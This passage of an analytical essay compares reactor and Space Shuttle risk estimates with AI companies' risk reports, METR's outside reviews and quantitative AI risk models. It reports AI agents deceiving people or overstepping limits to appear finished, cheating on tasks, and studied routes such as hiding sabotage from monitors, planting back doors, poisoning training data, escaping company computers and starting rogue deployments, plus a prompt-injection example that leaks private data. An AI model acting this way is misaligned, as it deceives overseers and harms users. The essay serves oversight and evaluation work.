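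Lochbaum also compared plants that should have had similar risks. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were built from the same blueprints, but a flood in the same electrical room was ten times more likely to melt the core at Callaway, according to the owners' figures. The Tennessee Valley Authority first put the chance of core damage at its new Watts Bar plant at one in 3,030 a year, against one in 26,525 at its older sister plant, Sequoyah. It then recalculated the Watts Bar figure as one in 12,500.

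The revision looks suspicious because Lochbaum says the first figure exceeded the NRC's safety goal. But he did not show which inputs the owner changed, and an outsider could not have told a convenient adjustment from a genuine correction. He also writes in his summary that Watts Bar was originally about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, but the figures in his text give about nine.

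Lochbaum's best evidence came from operating experience. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had calculated that a backup shutdown system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. At that rate, routine tests at all 35 American boiling-water reactors should have turned up one failure in 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum found three reports of disabled systems in less than two years, including one from Susquehanna itself. Owners must report equipment that falls short of its requirements even if it might have worked in an emergency, so the three may not all have been true failures. At least one was, because a severed pipe at Big Rock Point in Michigan had disabled the system for 13 years or more.

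The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied that October in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. It answered the count of violations well, citing a study of design violations that found about 8% had any safety significance in 1990 and about 1% in 1998. It also corrected Lochbaum's claim that analysts assumed reactor vessels could never fail. It was less convincing on sister plants. It said that such plants often differ in design, but its example was a pair in Florida that Lochbaum had not used. It did not discuss the change at Watts Bar or the disabled shutdown systems.

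The committee conceded that results depended partly on who did the analysis, that some assessments were deficient and that the field needed quality standards. It also acknowledged that Lochbaum had worked from outdated summaries because the owners' current assessments, which could have shown whether he was mistaken, were not public. It asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to correct this, but a later NRC memorandum still listed access to the plants' results as an unresolved concern.

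### The Space Shuttle

NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s but was moving away from them by the time reactor engineers adopted them. Bartel attributes this to the large uncertainties in the results. Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, attributed it to the agency head's fear that publishing one result would do irreparable harm. General Electric had calculated that NASA had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back safely. The estimate was far too low, since six of the seven crews sent to land did so and all seven came home. But by giving up the method, NASA also lost a way to rank the Shuttle's dangers.

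A failed seal in a booster rocket caused the Shuttle *Challenger* to break up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

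The managers could have checked their figure against the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. Feynman allowed that a mature design might fail only once in 50 flights, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. In a 1985 document, NASA argued instead that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

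The Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, the second time when *Columbia* broke up on its return in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights. With so few losses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 550 to one in 19, but the managers' figure is far outside that range. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the rate had been one in 100.

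The estimates for the main engines are harder to judge. According to Feynman, managers put the chance of engine failure at one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. The managers and the manufacturer's engineers gave the lowest figures and the independent consultant gave the highest, as one would expect if interest had shaped the estimates. But no engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle, and by the 3/*n* rule, 135 flights without such a loss show only that its chance was probably below one in 45 per flight. The flight record is therefore consistent with all of these estimates except perhaps the top of the consultant's range.

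Feynman suggested two reasons for the managers' overall figure. They may have wanted to assure the government that NASA was perfect so that it kept its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The flight record shows that the figure was wrong, but not which explanation is right. Ignorance of the technology explains little, since engineers in the same organisation, working on the same machine, estimated a failure probability 1,000 times higher. Feynman gathered the engineers' estimates after the accident, when a high figure was easier to give, but hindsight did not affect the count of rocket failures.

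The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression by Flight* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2011), a NASA study done as the programme was ending, used the agency's latest risk model to estimate how dangerous each earlier flight had been. It put the chance of disaster at about one in ten for the first flights, falling to about one in 90 by the end as NASA found and repaired faults. If so, the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was about ten times too low for the early flights. Self-interest is a less likely cause of that error, because the model included dangers that engineers understood only after the two accidents.

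The reconstructed risk of one in ten per flight may be somewhat pessimistic. *Challenger* was lost on the Shuttle program's 25th flight, and at that risk the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only 8%.

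## AI companies' risk reports and their outside reviewers

Reactors and the Space Shuttle eventually had enough accidents to test the estimates of their risk. AI companies' assessments can't yet be tested this way, because no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind they assess. Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of arguments about this danger, each ending in a verbal grade instead of a number. Anthropic graded the risk from its models' own harmful actions as "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the grade to "low".

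Engineers in several industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is an AI company's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because it was describing the risk it saw, not claiming to have kept that risk below a level fixed beforehand. A safety case fails if the system misses the standard, but a risk report has no such test, since the company can always choose a risk rating that fits what it found.

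### How Anthropic argued for "very low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for a requirement that Anthropic's own safety policy would impose once its models became more capable. The report assessed Claude Opus 4 for "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover harm that people cause by misusing a model.

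The argument in the pilot report, by Anthropic (2025), starts from three claims about the model:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. It made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and invented software functions that did not exist.
2. It cannot reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

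The second claim drew on three experiments. In the first, Opus 4 received an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and had to finish both without a monitor noticing. When it wrote out its reasoning, it could not keep from mentioning the side task. In the second, it deliberately tried to do machine-learning research badly. Either its sabotage was obvious often enough for a monitor to catch, or its work was still adequate. The third tested whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks, and the model did extremely poorly in the conditions closest to real use. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in any of the three.

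For the third claim, Anthropic looked for bad behaviour in simulated scenarios and in records of real use. It also cited trials in which auditors searched for faults that researchers had planted in a model.

Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, including undermining safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, escaping from the company's computers and distorting decisions inside a government. For each, it considered how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, the model's apparent goals, the company's chances of catching the model, and factors specific to that route. The evidence was strong against plans that needed long, careful work but weaker against single harmful acts. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets, which was also the route furthest from direct catastrophe. It concluded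 that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

This resembles an event tree without the numbers. A catastrophe requires the model to have harmful goals, be able to act on them and escape notice, and each step looks improbable. As with reactors, the result depends on whether the safeguards can fail together. A model that could recognise a test without writing about it might behave well in tests of its goals, do poorly on tests of its ability to deceive, and give the monitors little to find. That one hidden ability would weaken the evidence for several steps at once. Anthropic considered this possibility for each claim and thought it very unlikely, mainly because a model would need to reason visibly to work out such a strategy.

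Anthropic warned that losing any one of its main reasons for reassurance could raise the risk substantially, and that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its tests. It excluded two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the grade.

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, covered eight routes and made four general claims. None of them repeated the first of the three earlier claims, that the model was unreliable beyond tens of minutes. The closest was that the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult, given the company's security and monitoring. Anthropic again graded the risk "very low but not negligible", though more of its argument now depended on tests of the model's goals and honesty.

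### What "very low" means as a number

Anthropic declined to give a probability in 2025 because its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. Some of the experts polled for the 1957 reactor study had refused for much the same reason. That reason is respectable, and refusing avoids giving readers a figure like one in 5 billion that they might take too seriously. But without a number, nobody can tell how wrong the estimate is, or whether two people who agree with it have the same probability in mind.

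The risk labels have also been used inconsistently. The outside review of the pilot report called the risk "low" in its opening summary and "very low" later. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the grade for Opus 4.6 as low but not negligible. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that when Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, most press coverage led with the change.

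The closest thing to an official number for "very low" comes from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed the reports. In May 2026 it suggested that an answer of "<1%" in a staff survey would be closer to "very low" than the options Anthropic had offered. That survey asked about a model's abilities. For the probability of a catastrophe, most people would want "very low" to mean much less than 1%.

The table shows how much the choice matters. Its figures hold if a grade covers six months, the risk stays constant, and each period is independent of the others. In the middle column, the grade applies to each of four companies separately. In the last, it applies to the whole industry, as Anthropic applied it in February 2026 for the risk from automated research, assuming that every developer had similar models and practices.

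| Meaning of "very low" for six months | Chance of a catastrophe in five years, grade applies to each of four companies | Same, grade applies to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Anthropic's report describes the risk as "very low," which one reader could take to mean one in 100 and another one in 10,000. Both could endorse the report, though the first should be alarmed. The definition of sabotage is also hard to apply, because people could argue for years over whether a model's action had "contributed significantly" to a disaster, whereas whether a reactor core has melted is much clearer.

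Vague grades also make it hard to see how the parts of an argument combine. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training methods and a review of the actual training each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

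Each of the four lines of evidence has a weaker grade than the conclusion, so they have to reinforce one another to support it. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and a reader starts at even odds. If the four lines are independent, they divide the odds by 4, 4, 1.5 and 1.5, or 36 in total, and the probability falls to about 3%. If they share a weakness, they may justify little more than the strongest line does alone, which is 20%. Anthropic's wording is consistent with both results.

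### METR's first two reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do without supervision. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the pilot report and on the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report, samples of Anthropic's test data and a draft of the company's internal review. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company had not trained the model to conceal an ability. METR published the questions but was not allowed to publish the answers.

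Anthropic first reported that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only read the report would have missed the problem.

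METR depended a good deal on Anthropic's honesty because it could not check everything it heard. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

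The redactions covered training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research. METR thought they were justified because the details could help competitors or people planning misuse, and it noted that the public version marked each redaction. Of the redacted material, only the comparisons between models had affected METR's assessment. At METR's request, Anthropic stated publicly what kind of information it had shared about those comparisons.

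METR agreed with the grade but not with all of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might recognise a test or conceal a motive without writing down its reasoning, because reasoning that simple might not need words. It therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests of the model's goals. It also said the report did not explain how difficult it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. Anthropic's revisions had by then reduced METR's objections from six significant and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor ones. The Rasmussen team had been much less willing to correct its draft.

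METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March and covering Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had "significant" objections to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, and marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and METR expected models to recognise many of them as artificial. METR had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In its own tests of long tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had checked the two models differently.

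Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undetected faults in the other experiments. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five removals, though it quibbled with how two were labeled and thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one.

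METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the grade if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of heavy use would probably reveal a dramatic new ability, because many people would be trying to find one. But weeks without an incident are only weak evidence that a model won't commit a rare act of sabotage, and even weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity.

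### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic published a broader report later in February. METR reviewed its section on automated research, which covers the danger that a model could do a scientist's work and so speed up dangerous technology, including AI itself. The February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe in this way as very low. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show how far a model was from doing research alone. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

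The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. According to METR's March review, three of the 16 respondents first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

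METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) raises several objections to this survey. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result that Anthropic reported. The survey could not distinguish a risk of 45% from one of 1%, so it could not support a description of "very low" however many people took part.

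The survey's wording may also have pushed employees towards low answers. The survey opened by telling them that the company would use it for "ruling out" a higher level of danger, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR added that its own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

The follow-up conversations were only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if every conversation was fair, rechecking only the high answers can only lower the total. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Some of the five may well have misread a complicated question. Asking a few of the other eleven what they had meant would have shown whether some people had also misread it in ways that understated the risk.

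METR's outside review in March repeated the published claim that all five respondents had changed their answers, but one had not. By May, METR (2026) knew from correspondence that this respondent had not directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic agreed to correct the error, which was small but favoured the conclusion.

METR also objected to the logic of Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI development enormously without replacing anyone outright.

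METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the grade. It accepted the grade because its own tests placed Opus 4.6 below the relevant capability level and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but gives reasons to distrust the process that produced it.

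### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. Its 186 pages deal with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary, notes that only the misalignment section sets out a formal argument. In that section, Anthropic raised the grade to "low" but acknowledged that the evidence could still support "very low". The section covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

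The report disclosed a good deal that was embarrassing for Anthropic. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was that filters meant to stop a model helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for about eleven months, until April 2026. That gap was open when Anthropic published its February report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026), who had been sceptical of such reports, found this one moderately reassuring because the company had disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet, provided it was not leaving out the worst. Such disclosures are a good sign about a company's honesty, but this one also shows that an earlier assessment can overlook a failed safeguard that nobody has yet noticed or reported.

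Outside review came nearly ten weeks after publication, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's comments on the misalignment assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no way to discover a mistaken answer like the one about training pressure in 2025. The report's contents list also includes Claude's review of the same assessment. Claude can find errors, but as Anthropic's own model it is hardly disinterested.

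The second review was much more thorough. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

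This disagreement may matter more than one over the grade, because crossing a threshold is supposed to prompt action. Anthropic wrote the threshold for automated research, revised it after the February report and judged whether its own models had met it. The revision may have been an improvement, but an outsider's opinion on whether a model has crossed the threshold is still more useful before the company acts on its own judgment. METR's opinion arrived on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report. The report's evidence ended on 15 July, so it was nearly four months old by then.

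### Who set the terms

Anthropic decided what each report would cover. METR's 2026 reviews dealt with single reports or sections, and in May METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR could object that an argument was weak, but its reviews usually did not cover dangers that Anthropic had left out of a report.

Anthropic also had rights over what METR published, which changed with each agreement.

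| METR review | Anthropic's grade | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low | Full report, internal review, test data, written answers, one interview | Check before publication; no changes made |
| March 2026 | Very low | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; one minor point reworded |
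| May 2026 | Very low | Report, private supplement, survey questions | Redaction and veto; no redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Low | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto; minor wording changes |
| 5 November 2026 | Low | Private report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information |

Anthropic never used its veto, but the veto could still have affected what METR wrote. Readers see only the reviews that a company allows, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a sentence in advance. In the spring of 2026, METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, which was a partial safeguard because people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked one. METR (2026) also published its assessments of both the original and the corrected Opus 4.6 report, and recommended the assessment of the original to readers so that they could see the problems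 that Anthropic later fixed.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that the team had six members, that Anthropic provided their hardware and workspace, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. This addressed METR's main complaint about the earlier terms. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money or operations.

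According to METR, it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Donors who pay for work on AI danger are presumably worried about it, so METR has some reason to find the danger serious. It also needs the companies to keep giving it access, which is a reason to be gentle with them. These two interests push in opposite directions, and neither is as direct as Anthropic's interest in selling Claude.

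Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

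The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because the new access is only a company's promise and METR cannot compel Anthropic to change a grade or delay a model. The claim that social ties make the reviews worthless fits the record less well. In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, even though Anthropic could veto the text. But METR has accepted Anthropic's overall grade every time, which could mean that the grades were right or that the reviewers were slightly too friendly. The NRC put known critics on the Lewis Committee, so the friendlier members had to persuade people who disagreed. A similar mix of reviewers at METR would help show which explanation is right.

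### An assessment across four companies

In 2026, METR wrote its own risk assessment instead of commenting on a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI. METR chose the question, which was whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

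METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Its tests of ability include six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR also collected incidents of bad behaviour, some of which the companies had reported privately. Agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something flagrant to gain lasting power. It found that monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

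METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust. For example, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected the potential robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

The Frontier Risk Report covers nearly the same weeks as METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The two conclusions are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that a company can shut down is not a catastrophe, and the internal models may have been more capable than Opus 4.6. Still, few readers of "very low" would guess that agents might already be able to start such a deployment. The Frontier Risk Report's wording is more useful because it names the event, states what prevents it from becoming worse and predicts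 how that will change, so a later assessment could show it to be wrong.

The companies had no right to approve this report, but they could withhold or anonymise their own confidential information, and they could silently withdraw at any time before approving the use of that information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company started and then withdrew. METR disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to the conclusion, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships.

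Because of these concessions, customers, investors and regulators cannot tell which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. The company with the best monitoring would presumably have liked them to know. But METR probably could not have obtained access without the concessions, since no company had to take part. The four-company assessment therefore depends less on any single company's choice of scope than Anthropic's reports do, but it reveals less about individual failings than Anthropic's August report, which identified a safeguard that had failed and how long the failure lasted.

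### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group reviews a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before release. This ties the safety argument to a release decision, which Anthropic's periodic reports do not do by themselves. A company could go further and require a safety case both before its staff start using a model and again before release. Reviewers at each step could then stop a model before the danger arises, if they are willing to refuse colleagues who want to release it.

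If a safety case relies on monitoring, someone from outside the company also needs to test that monitoring. METR's *Updates* describe a test at OpenAI in October 2026, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such tests can reveal errors in a company's account of its safeguards that a reviewer could not find just by reading it.

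Google DeepMind has published a frontier safety policy describing how it intends to handle severe risks, and Google took part in METR's four-company assessment. METR's list of publications up to November 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but none of a comparable report from Google DeepMind. Outsiders have had far more of Anthropic's reasoning to criticise, so a longer list of published faults is poor evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than Google DeepMind's.

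## Reactor-style risk models applied to AI

Some researchers want to calculate the danger from AI the way Norman Rasmussen's team did for reactors, from its parts, instead of giving one overall grade. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues describe a general procedure for this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They turned it into a spreadsheet for assessors to fill in, which was still an early test version when the paper appeared.

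### From hazards to risk levels

A reactor analyst can begin with a list of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no such parts, so the assessors begin with the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and with what it could harm. They imagine each of these in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm the system could cause by doing a task well, such as planning an attack, or badly, such as advising power station operators.

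The assessors then trace each path from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system adds outside documents to its reference library, and someone plants one containing hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors can work forwards from the system, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leaked data, as in a fault tree.

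Each path gets one of six severity levels, which run from at least one death to at least 500 million, and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. To find the likelihood, the assessors split the path into steps and multiply:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. But multiplying the bands produces a wider one. If each of the three steps has a chance between one in 10 and one in 100, the whole path has a chance between one in 1,000 and one in a million. That range covers three likelihood levels, and the assessors still have to choose among them.

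A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the final report card shows the highest level that any path received. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. These rules make it harder for an interested assessor to hide a bad result by averaging it with better ones. However, the report card doesn't add the paths together, as Rasmussen's team did. Ten separate paths to the same disaster, each with a chance of one in 500, add up to about one in 50, but the report card would show the level for one in 500.

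The spreadsheet's likelihood scale also contains mistakes. Its everyday examples are meant to help assessors judge probabilities, but it lists four of a kind at poker (about one in 4,200) as less likely than one in 10,000, and a straight flush (about one in 70,000) as more likely. It also has no level for chances between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, the range in which the 1975 reactor study put its worst accident. These errors are easy to fix, but they are in the part of the tool that is supposed to make different assessors consistent.

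The procedure's most useful requirement may be that assessors log, for every path, their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Such a log would have spared the Lewis panel much of its searching through the Rasmussen report.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) had a much narrower scope and produced figures in dollars. Most of its lead authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing emails by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of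 a successful attempt.

They first estimated these four factors for a world without useful AI, mostly from industry and police reports. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular problems from two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In October 2025, the best results they used were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by an OpenAI system.

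No data connect benchmark scores to the success of real crimes, so the team relied on expert opinion. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached, nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. This is a form of the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their estimates after hearing one another's reasons.

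A single kind of attack required about 50 such estimates from each expert, so the nine human experts covered only one kind, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human expert then checked all of its answers for implausible values.

### The ransomware pathway in figures

The attackers in this scenario are gangs of about ten people who break in through a flaw in a company's public-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand money. Murray and colleagues started from an estimated 700 criminal affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of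 those break in through such a flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

Three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per gang each year, and the team settled on 200. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, beginning with the break-in (60%) and running the gang's software (50%) and ending with the encryption (80%). Multiplying all nine gives

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064,

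or one success in about 16 attempts. A success costs the victim $650,000 in recovery, plus a 30% chance of paying a $550,000 ransom, or about $815,000 on average. The expected damage without AI is therefore about $100 million a year.

The table repeats the multiplication with AI, using the most likely value that the simulated experts gave for each factor.

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
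|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected yearly damage | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

Together, the AI-related changes multiply the damage by about 2.5, and later by almost six, though none is dramatic alone. Much of the increase comes from factors other than the chance of success.

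The team's own simulation drew random values from the range for each factor. With 2025 AI, it gave damage between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, with a one-in-twenty chance of a lower figure and the same chance of a higher one. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 25 times for the Rasmussen study's core melt estimate. The simulation's most likely total was $103 million, nearly the same as the figure without AI. Comparing the two doesn't show AI's effect, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a simple product. Multiplying the simulation's inputs gives $260 million.

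The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the experts simulated by Claude did, in some cases over ten times as much. Claude's estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. An AI company's product therefore gave lower estimates of the danger from AI than independent people did. This is not evidence of bias, because nobody knows which group was right and the humans made mistakes too. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

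Some of the simulated results are plainly unreliable. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers gained 2025 AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than the original ones. Cutting off a long tail of high values lowers the average even if the attackers are just as dangerous. Claude also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI system that could solve harder problems, although it was told that the system could also solve all the easier ones.

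The benchmarks are a poor match for parts of the model. Lacking a better measure, the team used Cybench's cryptography puzzles to estimate how ransom negotiations would go. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet amateur phishing showed the largest increase from 2025 AI. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

### Where AI differs from a reactor

The reactor study's firmest inputs were failure rates for parts that engineers had watched fail many times. Attackers seldom report their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks, so the 60% chance of a break-in is a judgement. Records of successful attacks are better but can be ambiguous. Murray and colleagues read them as showing three or four successes per person per year. For ten gangs of ten people, that would mean about 350 successes and $285 million in damage without AI, nearly three times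 their own total. But some of the records count successes per "affiliate", a word Murray and colleagues use elsewhere for a whole gang. If it means a gang in the records too, there would be only about 35 successes and $29 million in damage.

Cybercrime is also the easiest of the dangers to model. Ransomware that costs small companies $100 million a year is not a catastrophe, and there is far less data on the worst dangers, such as engineered diseases or a loss of control over AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that a model of catastrophes cannot be checked against catastrophes that have not happened, and that waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose. The paper suggests testing single steps instead, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result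 with the model's assumption.

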